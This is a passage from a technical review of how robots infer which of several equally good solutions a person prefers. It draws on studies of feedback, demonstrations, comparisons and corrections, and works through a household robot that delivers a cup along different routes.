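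These results limit the explanation that Cederborg and colleagues gave for Pac-Man, because accepting every good strategy slowed learning in the small gridworld with pits. It may well have helped in Pac-Man, where the ghost's random turns force the agent into many different situations, much as random starting positions do. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Tasks* (2022) raises a similar concern about robots, that policy shaping may reduce exploration and so produce policies that work well only in a narrow range of situations.

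Sahni and colleagues note that the policy a teacher favours may not be the easiest to learn. With a household robot, what the resident wants may therefore conflict with what is quick to teach. If route B were harder to learn than route A, a resident who insisted on B from the first day would see more failures while the robot learned.

### When "bad" does not mean suboptimal

The single-policy teacher behaves like a person with a strong solution preference, because it labels an action "bad" even when that action is just as good for the task as the preferred one. Policy shaping treats the label as evidence that the action is suboptimal. This mistake does little harm while the preferred action remains available, and even produces the behaviour the teacher wants, but it matters when circumstances change.

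Suppose the resident has said "bad" about route A several times, and then somebody blocks route B with a box. She would now be happy with A, and nobody wants the robot to take the hall. On task reward alone, the robot would choose A 88% of the time. With C at 0.7, four earlier "bad" remarks reduce this to 33%, and after ten the robot takes the hall 99.7% of the time. The robot has wrongly learned that A is a poor way to deliver a cup, which the resident never meant. If the robot's state records whether the box is there, the old remarks no longer apply and this error disappears, but the robot then has to learn her preferences again in every new situation.

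A different value of C would not solve the problem. The formula treats mistaken remarks as independent, so repeated remarks quickly add up to near certainty. Cederborg and colleagues concede that this is an approximation, because a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. A solution preference is an extreme case, since the resident will reject A every time for the same reason. Setting C close to 0.5 would reduce the effect of these rejections, but it would also make the robot ignore her warnings about real mistakes.

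Teachers can also rate an action as bad because of what the learner did before. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, one group saw it walk straight through the green cells, another saw it take a detour around them, and a third saw it take the best route. In the last round, all groups saw the detour, and the researchers compared how they rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

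| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and to punish it when it was not. The step was identical in both cases, so the sign of the feedback cannot have been a fixed label for whether the action was optimal. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Their algorithm, COACH, interprets feedback this way, and they used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

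The same idea predicts when a solution preference will appear in feedback. Say the resident again values route B at 10.3 and the other two at their task returns. If the robot usually takes the hall, a switch to route A has an advantage of 3.0, and she says "good". Once the robot has learned route B, going back to A has an advantage of −0.3, and she says "bad". She would therefore call A "bad" only late in training. COACH can use both remarks, but it does not distinguish a loss of 0.3 in task return from a loss of 0.3 in the resident's enjoyment.

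Giving teachers separate channels for different kinds of feedback might help. Cederborg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which giving teachers a dedicated encouragement button led them to use the evaluation button less often to motivate the learner. A button for "that works, but I'd rather you did it differently" would apply the same principle to solution preferences. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) says more generally that feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that an agent should distinguish among these.

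### Later studies of teachers

Research since 2016 has looked more closely at how people teach, but seldom at tasks with several equally good solutions. In the simulations of *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), the consistency of advice mattered much more than its frequency, and when consistency was poor, extra advice slightly lowered the reward. A teacher with a stable preference may therefore be easier to learn from than one who approves of a route on some days and rejects it on others, even if both responses are reasonable.

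*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports a study in which an algorithm guided 26 people as they taught by demonstration. The study measured how long they took, their failed attempts and how well their teaching carried over to a similar task, but not which of several good solutions they preferred.

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the experiments, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted gaze and responses convinced people that it was learning, and they exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to suit it. If feedback also depends on the learner's apparent progress, as it did with the virtual dog, a teacher may say "bad" because she wrongly believes the robot has already learned something better.

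Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial to find out how mistaken beliefs about the environment affect feedback. They taught 211 people how movement works in a gridworld and then manipulated that understanding. The same design would suit the gridworld with pits, where some participants may have thought that even a trained agent could slip. None of these studies repeats the question that Sahni and colleagues asked, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 60–40 split.

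## Evidence from people who use or watch robots

In the gridworld with pits, 60% of participants discouraged the risky path, but they may have done so to prevent accidents during learning. People who ride in a self-driving car or watch a trained robot arm load a dishwasher don't have that reason, so their choices are better evidence about the solution itself. But real movements are seldom exactly equally good. A slower drive may also be safer, and a smoother arm movement may take longer, so researchers have to work out whether a person is choosing between equally good options or making a trade-off.

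### Choosing how a robot arm does housework

Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera (2026) ran two studies, with 10 and 20 participants, on how people want a robot to carry out tasks. In their method, the robot learns a movement from a demonstration, computes new versions of it, and offers ones that are Pareto-optimal for several objectives. A person's choice among these versions shows how she wants to balance the objectives.

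Participants in the 10-person study chose from a limited set of versions. Hertel and colleagues took the results as support both for their choice of objectives and for offering Pareto-optimal options. In the 20-person study, participants used a graphical interface to explore the possible versions of several tasks. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a press release from the publisher, ELSP, describes the procedure.

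1. The participant demonstrates a task, such as putting dishes into a dishwasher.
2. Over a series of interactions, the robot estimates what she likes and adjusts its version of the movement.
3. She demonstrates another task, such as closing the dishwasher.
4. The robot tries to reuse what it learned from the earlier task while it estimates her preference for the new one.

Preferences differed from person to person and from task to task. People wanted the robot to move differently when placing a dish than when closing the door, and the smoothness they preferred varied significantly between tasks. In general, though, participants wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had when demonstrating the tasks.

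However, a choice among Pareto-optimal options is not always a solution preference. If an interface offered the Pareto-optimal cup routes, the resident could pick route C, which is outside the near-optimal set. Researchers could measure task return separately and count only the choices that stay within a stated slack.

A Pareto-optimal menu can also leave out solutions that somebody would like, such as route B with a stop. A resident who wants the robot to pause while she clears a space on the desk could not choose that option, because the designer did not list pausing as an objective. If one person in ten preferred something outside the menu, a sample of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time.

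### Whether people want a car to drive as they do

A driving-simulator study had already found a gap between demonstrated and wanted behaviour. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, the students sat as passengers through four driving tasks, each in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own recorded driving and another participant's. The researchers did not tell them that their own driving was included. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jerks caused by the oversensitive steering, because some people in the pilot studies had recognised their own driving. After each task, participants rated every style on a seven-point scale for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

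In Basu and colleagues' study, nine of the 15 participants (60%) preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. That number alone is weak evidence, because chance could explain it. If a participant likes her own style best but gives another the top rating one time in five, through inattention or on a whim, she has a 59% chance of doing so at least once over four tasks.

The direction of the choices is better evidence. The researchers scored each drive for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Overall, participants preferred styles that were significantly more defensive than their own. The gap varied with the task and was significant only for tasks 2 and 3. The table gives the scores of the two cars the researchers had prepared. Higher scores mean more defensive driving, and zero is roughly the average participant's score.

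| Driving task | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing lanes behind a slowing car, then merging back | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| 2. The same with fast traffic in the next lane | −0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3. Left turn after a stop light | −1.82 | 0.77 |
| 4. Right turn on green | −1.49 | 0.72 |

In the left turn, the aggressive car's style was further from the average participant's than the defensive car's was, so random choices would have made the preferred style more aggressive than the participants' own driving on average. Participants instead preferred a more defensive style on average, which random choice does not explain. But in task 1, even the supposedly defensive car drove more aggressively than the average participant. A passenger who wanted a more cautious ride than her own driving could get one only if the other participant happened to drive that way. These limited options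 may fully explain why the average preferred style in this task was more aggressive than the participants' own driving.

People were also poor judges of how they drive. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had identified the wrong one. That is only somewhat better than guessing among the four styles, which would be wrong 75% of the time. The defensiveness of the style people thought was theirs correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

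Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. People who enjoyed a ride may also have been more inclined to say it resembled their own driving, since they gave both ratings in the same interview. Collecting the similarity ratings in a separate session would help distinguish these explanations.

Larger surveys cannot easily settle the question. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) describes a study that asked 352 people about their own driving. The sample is far larger than in any simulator study here, but self-reports record how people believe they drive, which may differ from how they actually drive.

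### Why people demonstrate one thing and want another

One reason is that few people can guide a robot arm as smoothly as they would like it to move. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports an experiment in which 15 people trained a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, and many of them struggled to steer it by remote control. One of the two training methods added 15 comparisons to the demonstration. Comparisons require no dexterity, so people who steer poorly can use them to correct what the robot learned from their demonstrations.

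Skill is unlikely to explain the driving results fully, because participants were licensed drivers and the researchers had smoothed their recordings. Being driven is a different experience from driving, and Basu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Even an accurate demonstration of what someone likes to do herself may therefore be a poor guide to what she wants a robot to do for her.

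The same can happen with the cup. The resident carries her tea along route A because it is quickest. She wants the robot to take route B because she will be sitting at the desk by then, and on route A it would block her view of the window. If the robot learns from her walks, it will learn the wrong route, and more data will make the error worse. Say she values the robot's trip along B at 10.3 and the other routes at their task returns. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 10, a person who cares only about task return is about 19 times more likely to take one walk along A than a person with her values. After three walks, the ratio is about 6,400. Hand tremor is less of a problem, since random jerks largely cancel out when a robot averages several demonstrations.

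Some users cannot demonstrate what they want. An exoskeleton, a powered frame, can help a person with paralysis to walk, but she cannot first show it the gait she would like. In a Caltech dissertation, Kejun Li notes that people may reject a gait that is stable in theory because it feels unnatural, uncomfortable or strenuous. Li generates candidate gaits from a model of muscles and bones, then asks the user for feedback on gaits within a limited region of interest, to keep her comfortable during the search. As a result, researchers learn little about gaits outside that region. Comfort is harder to separate from the task here than with route B, because a gait that exhausts the wearer after a few minutes is arguably a bad way to walk, whatever her tastes.

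### How much people differ

Hertel and colleagues found preferences specific to individuals, but a study with 20 people can give only a rough estimate of how common each preference is. If half of them chose one of two versions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole population that prefers that version would run from roughly 30% to 70%.

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assumed that a small number of dominant strategies would cover most of what people do. Their participants refinished the surface of a box held by an industrial robot, which had to move and tilt the box into a comfortable position. Fifteen people first provided examples by specifying both their own actions and the robot's.

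An algorithm sorted these examples into groups, starting at random. For each group, it estimated how likely each action was to follow every other. It then moved each example to the group whose estimates made it most probable, and repeated both steps until the groups stopped changing. The researchers increased the number of groups until adding another no longer made them much tighter. The resulting four groups differed in whether the box moved left or right and whether it was tilted and lowered. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each group, and the robot inferred a new worker's group from her hand movements.

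In the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 36 other people and analysed the answers of 30. Two had left part of a questionnaire blank, and the researchers dropped another four at random to keep the groups equal. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they directed every move by voice. They also found the robot with learned types more responsive than one whose types and rewards an expert had written by hand. The average completion time was 102.8 seconds with the learned types and 107.4 with voice commands, but the difference was not statistically significant.

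Every participant worked from four assigned positions, each of which called for a different placement of the box, and was told whether to refinish the left surface or the right one. The same person could therefore belong to one of the four types when she stood on the far left and to another when she stood on the far right. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can recognise which of a few arrangements a person needs at the moment, but it does not establish that people's preferences come in four kinds.

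In their comments, several participants said they preferred to direct the robot themselves, while others were glad to let it manoeuvre on its own. Participants who completed the task faster by voice tended to like voice control more, with a correlation of −0.58 between completion time and liking. Their preference may partly reflect their skill at giving commands, in which case practice could change it.

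People's first requests may also exaggerate how much their preferences differ. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior* tested a system for transporting material in an industrial facility. Users specified how the robot should behave, and the system then offered alternatives and revised the specifications based on their choices. Nearly all users accepted alternatives, the robot performed substantially better, and the specifications became more similar. A resident might likewise tell the robot to keep away from the window, then accept route A once she sees how much sooner her tea arrives. It would be unclear whether she never had much of a preference or gave it up for something she valued more.

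### Whether a preference lasts

The studies provide more evidence on whether preferences are stable between tasks than on whether they are stable over time. Basu and colleagues found that the gap between the driving style people preferred and their own style depended significantly on the driving task, though this is probably partly because task 1 had no cautious option. They collected one set of ratings for each task, so their data cannot show whether a passenger would have chosen the same ride a day later.

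Some methods depend on preferences carrying over from one task to another. In a set of slides, LIRA Lab, a robotics group at the University of Southern California, proposes learning a person's objectives while she does something simple, such as stacking blocks, and then using the learned reward for a real assembly task. The dishwasher results suggest that preferences may not carry over, at least for smoothness. A preference such as "raise all fragile objects higher", also from the slides, might transfer better because it concerns a kind of object.

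A person's choice can change even when their values haven't, though. Suppose the resident values the sofa side at 0.5 of task return wherever she is. In her flat, the sofa route lowers task return by 0.2, so she chooses it. In a friend's flat, it lowers task return by 0.8, which makes the sofa route worth 9.7 to her and the window route 10.0, so she chooses the window side. A robot that stored only "sofa side" would get the friend's flat wrong, while one that stored the value of 0.5 would get both right. To test whether preferences transfer, researchers therefore need to vary how much the preferred option lowers task return in each task, as well as record which option people pick.

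Hong and colleagues showed that their robot arm could apply a known style to a new task when somebody requested it. They did not test whether the same person would still request that style for the new task, and the only way to find out is to ask her again.

### Telling a preference from noise

People forced to choose between two options will give an answer even if they do not care. If 20 indifferent residents each choose once between routes A and B, about ten will pick each route. The result would be the same if ten residents strongly preferred A and ten strongly preferred B. Asking everyone again a week later would distinguish the two cases, because residents with a real preference would mostly repeat their answer, while indifferent residents would do so only about half the time.

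More repetitions make the distinction clearer, but chance can still produce convincing patterns. A person who chooses at random between two routes will pick the same one in at least eight out of ten trials about 11% of the time. Among 20 such people, about two would seem to have a clear preference. With a threshold of nine out of ten, the probability falls to about 2%.

The order of the options has to vary too, since otherwise a bored participant who always picks the first clip will look consistent. Researchers should also disguise the repetitions, much as Basu and colleagues disguised people's own driving, because participants may otherwise remember their earlier answer and repeat it just to be consistent.

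The most useful addition is a "no preference" answer, along with a separate answer for people who cannot compare the options. The table shows what to expect from three residents who would look the same if each were forced to choose once and picked route B.

| Resident | Forced choice, repeated | Extra answers allowed | Route A made two seconds faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B | B nearly every time | B | still B, unless the preference is very weak |
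| Indifferent | A and B about equally often | "no preference" | A |
| Cannot compare | no reliable pattern | "cannot compare" | still cannot say |

"No preference" is also the easiest button for a tired participant to press. Mixing questions that offer it with questions that force a choice would reveal this problem. If a resident says "no preference" whenever she can but picks B nine times out of ten when she has to choose, she probably has a mild preference she didn't think worth mentioning.

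Participants should also consider the options good solutions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* had people rate separately whether the robot accomplished the task well and whether it did what they wanted. Researchers could ask both questions after each route. If the resident scores A and B equally on the first question but scores B higher on the second, the routes are a perceived tie and she has a solution preference for B.

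Such an experiment would take each participant longer than a single choice, and more choices per person would not make up for having few people. If 20 residents make ten choices each, the 200 answers are enough to show how consistent most of them are, but the estimate of how widely tastes vary still comes from only 20 people.

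## Inferring which solution a person favours

An experimenter can have the same person choose between two routes ten times and look for a pattern. A household robot usually has to act on less evidence, perhaps a few demonstrations and an occasional answer to a question. In most methods, the robot considers several hypotheses about what the person values, calculates how probable her behaviour would be under each, and gives more weight to those that predicted it best.

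### What a few demonstrations of route B show

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the resident: either she cares only about task return, or she also values distance from the window at one point per unit. With that bonus, routes A, B and C are worth 10.0, 10.8 and 9.0 to her. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03 if she cares only about return, but chooses B with probability 0.62 if she also values distance.

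One demonstration of B therefore favours the preference by only 0.62 to 0.44, or 1.4 to 1. A robot that began with even odds would then be 59% sure of the preference. Five demonstrations of B in a row raise the odds to 5.6 to 1, or 85%. Even five identical choices are not decisive, because a person who likes distance would make them only 9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for somebody with no preference.

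The result depends heavily on β, which the designer usually has to guess.

| β | Chance of B without a preference | Chance of B for someone who likes distance | Odds after one B | Odds after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.0% | 36.3% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 1 | 43.8% | 61.9% | 1.4 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 11.9% | 99.97% | 8.4 to 1 | about 41,000 to 1 |

The demonstrations are the same in every row. With β at 10, a 0.2 difference in task return would lead a person without a preference to take route A most of the time, so each trip along B is strong evidence of a preference. With β at 0.1, she hardly notices the difference between any of the routes, and her choices carry almost no information. Near-ties are hard to interpret because the robot has to know how sensitive the person is to small differences before it can infer a preference from her choice.

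In principle the robot can also estimate β. With β = 1, the resident who likes distance would take the hall on about one trip in ten, and taking it more often would suggest that she is more erratic. But the robot needs dozens of trips to estimate that frequency. The calculation also treats the five demonstrations as independent. If the resident gave them all on one morning, while standing next to the sofa, they provide little more evidence than a single demonstration would.

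### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Many more demonstrations would settle which route the resident takes, but not how much she values distance from the window. Suppose the robot knows that she always picks the route she values most, and that this is B. If she values each unit of distance at w points, A is worth 10.0, B is worth 9.8 + w and C is worth 7.0 + 2w. B is best for every w between 0.2 and 2.8, so the exact value within that range makes no difference in this flat. It would matter in a flat where moving one unit away from the window lowers task return by one point, because a resident with w = 0.5 would prefer the window route and one with w = 2 would not.

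The resident may instead prefer the sofa side, regardless of the window. If that preference is worth one point, B is 68% likely under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and five demonstrations favour this explanation over a preference for distance from the window by only 1.6 to 1. If somebody moved the sofa under the window, the two explanations would lead to opposite routes.

Other differences between reward functions do not affect the choice of route. Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged, and so does giving the robot a point when it enters the kitchen and taking the point back when it leaves. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it is consistent with anything a perfectly rational person does. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that, for such reasons, inverse reinforcement learning cannot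 recover the exact reward function.

Their own results concern people who are still finding out what works. A resident who has just moved in may try all three routes before she settles on one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per decision, compared with doing the best thing from the start, shrinks towards zero. A robot can then do well by copying her most recent action in each state, because its total loss exceeds hers by at most a fixed amount. But for any method of estimating her rewards, there is a no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks. In general, her behaviour shows only which action she prefers in each state. For example, two residents can settle on route B equally fast even if one finds route A almost as good and the other strongly dislikes it.

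The robot can infer more if the learner's choices approach the Boltzmann model, because the frequency of her mistakes then depends on how much she prefers one option to another. Suppose the resident ends up taking B on 62% of trips, A on 28% and C on 10%. With β = 1, the logarithm of 62/28 gives the difference in value between B and A, 0.8, and the logarithm of 62/10 gives the difference between B and C, 1.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a method based on such frequencies works when the robot knows β and the sum of all the rewards.

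The preferences of a slightly erratic person are then easier for the robot to infer than those of a perfectly consistent one. This holds only if she errs as the formula assumes, choosing worse options less often. If she takes the hall one day in ten because she likes a change, the robot will misread the habit as a measure of how good the hall is. Designers can narrow the range of possible rewards by treating the task part as known and learning only the personal part, as in the calculations above, but w remains uncertain.

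### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

A comparison lets the robot choose what it learns about. If it shows the resident routes A and B and she picks B, her answer favours a liking for distance by 1.5 to 1 with β = 1, and five such answers favour it by 8.5 to 1. Five demonstrations gave only 5.6 to 1. Demonstrations are weaker evidence here because the resident can also take the hall, which appeals to a person who likes distance and so makes her less likely to choose B.

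On the other hand, a demonstration can introduce a route the robot had not considered, whereas a comparison only lets the resident choose among routes the robot has already found. Another drawback of demonstrations is that people may want a robot to do something different from what they do themselves.

Corrections fall in between. In coactive feedback, the approach that Jain and colleagues used with robot arms, the robot proposes a trajectory and the person changes it into a slightly better one. The robot then adjusts its estimate of her reward towards the features of the improved version. For the cup, a simple form of the update is

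new w = old w + step size × (distance of corrected route − distance of proposed route)

Suppose the robot starts with w = 0 and a step size of 0.1. It proposes A, and the resident changes the route to B. After two such corrections, w is 0.2 and the routes tie at 10.0. After a third, w is 0.3, the robot proposes B, and the corrections stop. These updates don't require knowing β or the best possible route.

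But the robot has learned only enough to get this choice right. If the resident's true w is 0.5, the estimate of 0.3 stays too low because she has no reason to correct the robot again. In a flat where the more distant route lowers task return by 0.4, she would still want that route, but the robot would propose the other one until she had corrected it twice more.

Small corrections also work only when small improvements exist. In the flat, a small push from route A towards the sofa sends the robot into the table. The resident has to move it all the way to B, which is almost a full demonstration. Coactive feedback is better suited to choices along a continuous scale, such as how high to carry the cup, where each nudge can produce a slightly better solution.

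### Choosing which question to ask

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what goes wrong when a robot chooses questions based only on its own uncertainty. Suppose the robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart, so the answer would be close to random.

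Volume removal chooses the question that is expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about what the person prefers. Asking the person to compare two identical trajectories is provably an optimal solution, although the answer teaches the robot nothing. Designers got useful questions from volume removal only because their search procedures tended to stop before reaching that optimum.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the greatest information gain:

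information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty about her answer that would remain if the robot knew what she valued, averaged over the hypotheses. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the robot can't predict.

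The table applies the formula to the cup routes, assuming the person is equally likely to have no preference or to value each unit of distance at one point.

| Question | Information, β = 1 | Information, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.04 bits | 0.72 bits |
| A or C? | 0.07 bits | almost none |
| B or C? | 0.01 bits | almost none |

With β = 10, the only useful question is which of the two near-optimal routes the person prefers, since either person would reject the hall, C. With β = 1, asking about A and C is more informative, even though C is outside the near-optimal set and neither person would want the robot to take it regularly. A and C differ by two units of distance, and somebody who likes distance would pick C 27% of the time, compared with 5% for somebody who doesn't. Limiting questions to near-optimal candidates can therefore waste some of the resident's time if her answers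 are noisy.

In a user study, Bıyık and colleagues asked each participant 30 questions, half chosen by each method. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated settings, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. A 2026 method for following up demonstrations also selects its questions by information gain. The weakness of this criterion is that it relies on the model of the person to predict which questions are easy, so if β is wrong, the questions will be ranked wrongly.

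### "About equal" and "cannot compare"

A forced choice between two options that feel the same adds noise, so Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". Their model has a minimum perceivable difference δ, which is in the same units as the reward. With r(A) and r(B) as the values of the two options to the person, the probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(A) − r(B)))

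P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1)·P(A)·P(B)

When δ is 0, the probability of an "about equal" answer is 0 and the model reduces to the Boltzmann model. The next table shows the predictions for routes A and B with δ = 1.

| Resident | "A" | "B" | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Likes distance | 14% | 45% | 41% |

"About equal" is a common answer in both rows, so it hardly helps to tell the two residents apart. But it gives a resident who would otherwise guess another option, so an answer of "B" now moves the odds by 1.9 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. Bıyık and colleagues saw the same effect in simulation. With information-gain questions about driving, simulated users gave 3.5 wrong answers on average when they had to choose. With the extra option they gave 1.7, and although they also answered "about equal" nine times, learning was faster overall than when they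 had to choose.

When a person compares two routes and answers "about equal", this indicates that she thinks they do the job equally well if the robot asked which does it better, but that she has no preference if it asked which she would rather have.

Neither meaning fits the resident who has to choose between waking a guest and disturbing her father. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add a fourth answer, "incomparable". In their model, each option has a separate value for each of d objectives. The model gives each possible answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score:

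- "First is better" scores half the sum of the differences across all objectives.
- "Second is better" scores the negative of that.
- "Equal" scores a constant α, which represents how readily the person declares a tie.
- "Incomparable" scores γ·√d·(standard deviation of the differences) + β′, so it rises when the objectives pull in different directions. The numbers γ and β′ describe how sensitive the person is to conflict and how readily she gives this answer anyway.

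Suppose one route is 3 points better for the guest and 3 points worse for the father. With α = 1, β′ = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts "incomparable" with probability 94% and "equal" with probability 4%. If the routes are identical for both people, "equal" becomes the most likely answer at 48%. The differences add up to zero in both cases, so a model that used only each route's total score would make the same prediction for both. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's earlier model for ties. Removing "equal" as well gives the ordinary Boltzmann model for two options.

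The extra expressiveness makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in clear-cut cases has a convex loss function, so a learning algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution. With two objectives, the answers determine the person's values except for the scale of the conflict and which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The robot could then infer that the resident is torn, but not which objectives she is torn between, and it would have to ask her in words.

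The designer must also specify the number of objectives in advance. Only proofs and an illustrative gridworld support the model, so it is unclear whether people would reserve the fourth answer for real conflicts or also use it when a question confuses them.

### What people judge when they compare clips

So far the resident has compared complete routes. Researchers often show people short clips instead, and then it matters whether a person judges what happens in the clip or where it leads. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), compare two accounts. On the usual one, people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. On the alternative, they prefer the clip with the lower regret, which measures how far it departs from the best possible behaviour:

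regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the most reward the robot can still earn from a given point. The regret formula assumes that outcomes are not random. For random outcomes, Knox and colleagues adjust it so that a good decision with an unlucky result still has no regret.

Suppose the cup robot receives a reward of −0.1 for each second that passes. In one clip it drives towards the desk for two seconds, and in another it drives away from it for two seconds. Both clips have a partial return of −0.2. The first has a regret of zero, because the robot has to make that part of the trip anyway. The second has a regret of 0.4, because the robot has wasted two seconds and needs two more to get back. Most people would prefer the first clip, a preference that regret explains but partial return does not.

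The difference also affects what a robot infers about which solution a person prefers. If the resident sees clips of the first two seconds of routes A and B, nothing she likes or dislikes has happened yet, but she can see that one route leads past the sofa, and she picks it. A robot that assumes partial return has to attribute her choice to a reward for the steps towards the sofa shown in the clip. It may then learn to value those steps even on trips that end elsewhere.

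Partial return has another weakness when trips can differ in length. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every second turns a penalty of 0.1 per second into a gain of 0.1, so the robot would maximise its return by never arriving. The addition raises the partial return of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them cannot distinguish the altered reward from the original. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always suffice to identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not.

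To test whether partial return or regret better predicts people's preferences, researchers taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and asked them to choose between pairs of clips. They excluded "can't tell" answers and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the task. The prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. The partial-return model gave the actual answer a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The improvement is consistent but modest, and both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. With enough data, both models led to near-optimal behaviour, but the regret model did so more often with small datasets.

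The two models predict the same answers for complete trips that begin at the same starting point and have deterministic outcomes, because V*(start) is the same for both trips and no reward remains to be earned at the end. A robot that shows the resident routes A and B from start to finish can therefore use either model, though this takes more of her time.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the preference model, rather than the reverse. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to use one of these measures, or changed the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" to one about which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making.

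| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the measure | 39 to 43 | significant | significant |
| Training in the same game | 10 | significant | significant |
| Training in one game, then testing in another | 10 | significant | no effect |
| Changing the question | 9 | significant but small | small, not significant |

People trained to use partial return followed it well, but the robot learned worse reward functions from their answers than from the untrained group's, probably because partial return leaves so much undetermined. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging clips moved people significantly towards regret instead.

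These experiments provide little direct evidence about taste, because the researchers had told all the participants what each outcome was worth. The researchers could therefore check that only the answers changed and not the underlying values. Nobody can make that check for a resident's own preference for route B. A question about good decision-making could easily lead her to judge the routes by task return and choose A, so a robot that needs to learn her preference should ask which route she would rather have.

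### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

People who teach a robot by demonstration can't attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to a person. That distance then varies across her demonstrations, and a robot that assumes they fully reflect her preferences may conclude that she does not mind the mug passing close to people, or even likes it.

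Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this variation to decide what to ask. Their method begins by sorting the features of the task into three groups. The robot detects from the demonstrations which relevant features the teacher controlled well and which she left underspecified, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then revises its initial estimate of her reward:

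- For features she controlled well, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, it discards that information and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it sets the weights close to zero.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the information-gain rule automatically selects questions about them. The robot can also explain which feature each question is about and ask the person to concentrate on it.

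In simulations with ten demonstrations, the revised starting point improved on standard questioning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer questions about the coffee task with and without the revised starting point and the explanations. Each component significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two together helped more than their separate effects combined. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but they did not clearly rank the versions with explanations higher.

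However, the participants worked from stated objectives rather than their own wishes, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of underspecified features. The study therefore tested the questions but not the robot's ability to work out what to ask about.

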